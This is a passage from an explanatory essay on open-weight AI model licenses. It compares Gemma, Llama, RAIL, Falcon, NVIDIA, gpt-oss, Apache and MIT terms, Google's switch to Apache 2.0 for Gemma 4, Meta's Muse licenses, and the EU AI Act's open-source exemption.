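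Most companies that complain about these licenses are more concerned about money and risk than about the definition of open source. After Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, TechCrunch reported that developers considered its license risky for commercial use. Florian Brand of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence told the outlet that many companies approve only standard licenses, so they have to spend time and money on a custom one. Small companies without lawyers tend to avoid such models. A standard license saves that time and money because lawyers have read it before. Richard Fontana, an open-source lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, recommended Apache 2.0 for model weights partly because it is "widely used and widely understood".

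If a policy can change, a company's lawyers may have to repeat their review. A developer's blog post, *Gemma 4 apache license matters more than benchmarks* (2026), complained that the older Gemma license had clauses that Google "could update at its discretion". The post argued that these clauses were an "absolute nightmare" for large companies, though individual developers would ignore them.

Companies also worry about late enforcement. Eric Tramel, a scientist at the data company Gretel, described to TechCrunch a strategy in which a developer gives a model away, waits to see which businesses succeed with it, and then uses the license to force its way into their markets. A changeable policy would make this easier, because the developer could write a ban aimed at the business whose market it wanted. Tramel was describing a fear, and neither Meta nor Google is known to have done this. Meta's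 lawyers did send a legal notice in 2026 to Heretic, a small open-source project that works with local language models, according to *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*, but the legal grounds are not fully public.

Despite these complaints, the licenses may not have kept most people away. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) put total downloads of Gemma models at more than 400 million and the number of variants at more than 100,000, nearly all under the old terms. Downloads are a poor guide to commercial use, since one person may download a model many times and never build a product. Hobbyists and researchers may have used Gemma freely while cautious companies stayed away.

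Missing licenses also create legal doubt. Nearly 60% of the models labeled "open" in figures from the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* had no license. A careful company has even less reason to rely on these models than on those with custom licenses, because nobody has clearly given it permission to use them.

### The safety case for rules that can be updated

The best reason to keep a usage policy changeable is that people find new ways to misuse a model after its release. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer who helped draft the RAIL licenses, told the 2022 panel that a developer who releases a model openly does not really know how people will use it. For example, a list written in early 2024 might not mention chatbots that act as romantic partners for teenagers. If such products turned out to be harmful, a company with a fixed list could do nothing about its older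 models. The RAIL Initiative calls its own list of harmful uses "only a starting point" and has been working on a formal process for adding to it.

The Open Source Initiative draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. If nobody can predict how people will use a model, nobody can predict which bans will block valuable uses. The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to omit a ban that might have prevented harm or to impose one that might stop a useful product whose maker did nothing wrong.

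The safety argument also depends on a new ban affecting people who already have the model. If Google banned romantic chatbots for teenagers, an anonymous developer running such a service on a downloaded copy of Gemma could ignore the ban, and Google might never find out. The ban would add even less protection against criminals, who are already breaking the law and the existing policy.

A large, well-known company would probably react differently. Villa told the 2022 panel that license terms are "most effective against large entities with legal departments", because their lawyers read the terms, and much less effective against individual bad actors. Villa also said that governments and big businesses do many of the things that people want to regulate in AI. An updated ban could therefore prevent some harm. It could also affect small users indirectly, through websites such as Civitai that run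 models for them.

Even supporters of use restrictions expect modest results. Muñoz Ferrandis thought they might prevent a "very minimal percentage of misuses", and considered that worthwhile. Kat Walsh, the general counsel of Creative Commons, had grown skeptical of using copyright licenses to control behavior, because many of the people whose norms matter have never read one. McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, favor use restrictions but argue that developers urgently need tools to track whether anyone follows them. Developers need such tools even more when they update a rule, because they must also find out who has heard of the change.

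A new law would apply to more people than a new usage policy, because it would bind anonymous developers as well as large companies, whether or not they had accepted a license. Police and regulators could also investigate violations. The Free Software Foundation would add that voters can remove the legislators who wrote the law. But legislatures are slow, and a company could edit its policy in a day, so changeable rules have some value as a stopgap, mainly against businesses that operate openly and want to stay on good terms with Meta or Google.

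Google's safety measures for Gemma relied heavily on decisions made before release. In its 2024 post, Google said it had held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models when testing for abuse, because developers have fewer ways to limit harm once a model is open. A company that discovers a new danger can also write a ban into the license of its next model, as Meta does with its separate policies. Older copies would stay under the old rules, but an updated policy is least likely to affect those held offline anyway.

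## Other ways to limit use, and Google's move to Apache 2.0

A company can list a model's forbidden uses in the license itself instead of on a web page that it can edit. The RAIL licenses do this in an attachment. BigScience used an early RAIL license for its language model BLOOM in 2022, and Stable Diffusion came out later that year under a similar one, the CreativeML Open RAIL-M license. Attachment A of that license forbids, among other things, giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. Anyone who accepted the license in 2022 still has the same list today. A longer list from the RAIL Initiative would apply only to models whose developers adopt it.

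The Gemma terms closely resemble this license. Both require anyone who passes the model on to include the use restrictions in their own agreements, and both reserve a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". The main difference is that Google put the list of restrictions on its website instead of in an attachment.

A fixed list needs only one legal review, but its mistakes are hard to correct. Suppose BigScience came to regret a ban in the BLOOM license. It could offer BLOOM again on more generous terms, but developers who had built on the model would already have copied the ban into their customer agreements and would have to change those one by one.

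### Licenses with an express right to change

Falcon is a family of models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research center in Abu Dhabi. TII keeps the usage policy for Falcon 180B on a separate page. In the model's 2023 license, TII warns that it may update the policy and tells users to watch the page. TII therefore has a better answer than Google to the *Douglas* ruling, which held that customers need not keep checking a website for changes, because Joe Douglas's contract had no such instruction. TII could still lose under *Stover*, where the court required notice of a change even though the contract allowed changes.

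TII has also changed its terms in users' favor. In May 2023, it released Falcon 40B under a license that required commercially successful users to pay royalties, then switched the model to Apache 2.0 within about a week. The change only removed duties, so users had no reason to object.

The 2025 text of NVIDIA's Open Model License lets the company update the whole agreement, but only to comply with legal and regulatory requirements. A user who rejects the new version must stop using the model and anything derived from it. NVIDIA could not easily use this clause to ban a competitor's product, since no law would require that. But if the US government restricted exports of model weights, NVIDIA could rewrite the terms for users abroad. The license also requires users to follow NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms, which are on a separate web page, so it raises the same question about later edits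 as the Llama license.

### Apache 2.0 with and without a usage policy

The Apache 2.0 license has no list of forbidden uses. It gives the user a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright license, and a patent license that ends if the user sues someone for patent infringement over the licensed work. The MIT license lets people deal in the software "without restriction". Neither has a clause that lets the author add conditions later.

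OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0 and included a short usage policy in the download. The policy commits users to obeying the law but doesn't forbid any specific industries or products. An electric company could therefore use gpt-oss to run a power grid if the law allowed it. Because the policy comes with the weights, a later edit on OpenAI's website would not change the copy a user already has.

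It is unclear whether even this short policy is binding, because the Apache license does not refer to it. If it is, a user who broke a local law could also breach a promise to OpenAI. The Open Source Initiative objected to the same effect in the Llama license. For most businesses, the policy adds almost nothing to their existing duties.

| License | Restricts uses? | Can the company change the restrictions later? | Deciding term |
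|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Yes, on a web page | Unclear | Gives an address for "the most recent copy" of the policy |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | Yes, on a web page | Yes, though perhaps not for existing users | Google "reserves the right to update" the policy |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M (2022) | Yes, in the license | No | The forbidden uses are those in Attachment A |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Yes, on a web page | Yes | Users should watch the policy's page for updates |
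| NVIDIA Open Model License (2025) | Yes, partly on a web page | Yes, for legal or regulatory reasons | Users must accept the updated license or stop |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Unlawful uses only | No, for copies already downloaded | Users agree to obey the law |
| Apache 2.0 | No | No | The copyright license is "perpetual" and "irrevocable" |
| MIT | No | No | Users may deal in the software "without restriction" |

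### Gemma 4

Google stopped using its custom terms for new Gemma models on April 2, 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. The models range from small ones for phones and similar devices to one with 31 billion parameters. They are the first Gemma models under a license that the Open Source Initiative has approved.

Google gave three reasons for the change: autonomy, control and clarity. Autonomy meant the freedom to modify the models and build on them, and control meant the ability to run them privately on one's own hardware. Users of the older models could already do both, within the limits of the usage policy. Clarity has the most to do with the license. Google came close to admitting that its own terms had been an obstacle when it said developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

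In the same announcement, Google did not repeat its 2024 argument that releasing a model without restrictions "can raise risks". Google may have decided that the usage policy prevented too little harm to justify the trouble it caused. Competition probably mattered too. By the end of 2025, developers could choose gpt-oss or Alibaba's Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, or DeepSeek's R1 under the MIT license. So a company whose lawyers approved only standard licenses had little reason to make an exception for Gemma.

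The move to Apache 2.0 removed the Prohibited Use Policy and Google's right to update it. It also removed Google's right to restrict suspected misuse remotely, the duty to write Google's rules into contracts with customers, and Google's claim over models trained on Gemma's output. A bank can use Gemma 4 to make automated loan decisions if it complies with lending law. Distributors must still include the license, keep existing notices and mark any files they changed. Google could choose a stricter license for its next model, but that license could not add a ban for people who already have Gemma 4.

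Google's earlier Gemma models remain under the old terms. A company with a product built on Gemma 3 therefore still has to follow the usage policy, which Google can still edit.

Such a company could move to Gemma 4, but it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, and the old terms might still apply to the new model. Suppose it trains Gemma 4 on thousands of answers from its Gemma 3 assistant so that customers notice no difference. The resulting model would be a Model Derivative under the old terms, because the company used Gemma 3's output to make another model perform similarly. The Apache license on Gemma 4 would not cancel the company's earlier agreement with Google. To avoid this, the company would need training data from another source, much as the Swallow team rebuilt its data before it adopted Apache 2.0.

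### Why an Apache license does not settle the OSAID question

Apache 2.0 determines what people may do with the files they receive. The OSAID also requires the developer to publish the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system. The developer does not have to publish all the training data, but it must describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This description must include where the data came from and how the developer selected and processed them.

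Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, falls far short of this. Meta's model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, covers the origin of the training data in one sentence. It names public data, data from third parties and information from Meta's own products and services, which outside contractors and Meta's staff then curated. That description is not enough to build an equivalent system. The card lists several versions of the weights and some supporting components as released, but no training code. Google likewise offered no training code or account of the data when it announced Gemma 4.

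When the Open Source Initiative tested its definition on existing models in 2024, it found that BLOOM and Falcon would probably qualify if their developers changed the legal terms. The developers had disclosed enough about how they built the models, but their licenses restricted use. Google's T5, an older language model, was among the few that met both the disclosure and licensing requirements.

The Apache license matters most to a business worried about new bans, because it removes Google's power to add them. The missing information matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their copyrighted work or private messages, or to repeat the training with different data.

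### Meta's licenses in late 2026

The Llama terms still apply to the Llama models, but Meta has not used them for its newest releases. Llama 4, from April 2025, is the latest Llama on Meta's developer site, where the company describes the license as "bespoke". ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalog of license texts, lists the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025* as "Proprietary Free", a category for material that costs nothing but is not open source.

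Meta's newer models belong to a family called Muse. Hugging Face, in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), welcomed the August release of Muse Glimmer as open source, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called its Apache license "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Meta presented the release as part of a contest with Chinese developers. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) quotes an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted American open-source models "to be the best globally" and called for removing hurdles that held them back. The quoted passage does not mention licenses, but a standard license removes one such hurdle for business users.

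Muse Glimmer still has a usage policy, which the model card links to under the heading "Responsible Use", next to advice on safety testing. But the card gives the license simply as Apache 2.0, which does not incorporate any such policy. The card describes unlawful uses, and any uses that the Apache license prohibits, as "out-of-scope". The policy may therefore be only a recommendation for someone who downloads the weights, unless they separately agree to follow it. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, can make the policy a condition of its own service. It tells customers that their rights are subject to the model's "terms and usage policy".

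Two months later, Meta went back to a custom license for a much larger model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model under the "Muse Model License", whose "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free. This wording implies that other developers must pay or make a separate agreement. *Muse Spark Open* (Fernandez, 2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative does not recognize the license and advises companies to have a lawyer check it before they start building.

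Meta's announcement does not mention a usage policy or a right to change the terms, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the new license has the same weakness as the Llama license. The announcement does show that Meta chooses its terms model by model, so a developer who adopts Muse Glimmer cannot assume that its successor will have the same license.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

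License restrictions can also affect a company's duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the models. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

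On July 18, 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on who qualifies for the EU AI Act's open source exemptions. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. To qualify, the license must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, a license that withholds any of these rights does not count as free and open source.

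The guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify a model from the exemption: limiting it to research or non-commercial use, forbidding redistribution, restricting companies above a certain number of users, and requiring a separate commercial license for particular uses. A provider may still require users to credit the developer, and may verify users' identities for safety reasons if it does not discriminate unfairly. The Commission is more lenient than the OSD in also allowing bans on uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the bans are proportionate and do not single out particular people or groups.

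Llama 4 does not qualify for the exemption because of its 700-million-user threshold, whatever the Commission thinks of its usage policy. Muse Glimmer's Apache license meets the conditions, provided that the separate policy does not restrict use. Muse Spark Open probably does not qualify, since some developers apparently need other commercial terms. It might not qualify under any license, because the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* points out. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion parameters at a time, would reach that level after training on about 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text).

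The older Gemma models are a harder case. Google could defend its ban on automated decisions about jobs, housing and insurance as a protection of fundamental rights. The ban on sexually explicit material would be harder to defend because it covers lawful content made by and for adults. A regulator would have to decide whether such a ban is a proportionate safety measure or an ordinary restriction on use.

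This assessment could change because Google can edit the policy. If Google banned products that compete with its own, the ban would have no safety purpose, and all the older Gemma models could lose any claim to the exemption because they share one policy. This gives Google some reason to add only bans it can justify on safety grounds.

An edit could also create work for other companies. Under the guidelines, a business that modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power of the original training generally becomes the provider of the modified model. If it started from Gemma 3, it would have to pass on Google's use restrictions, so its claim to the exemption would partly depend on a page that Google controls. If Google added a ban on commercial use to that page, the business might have to write documentation it had not expected to need.
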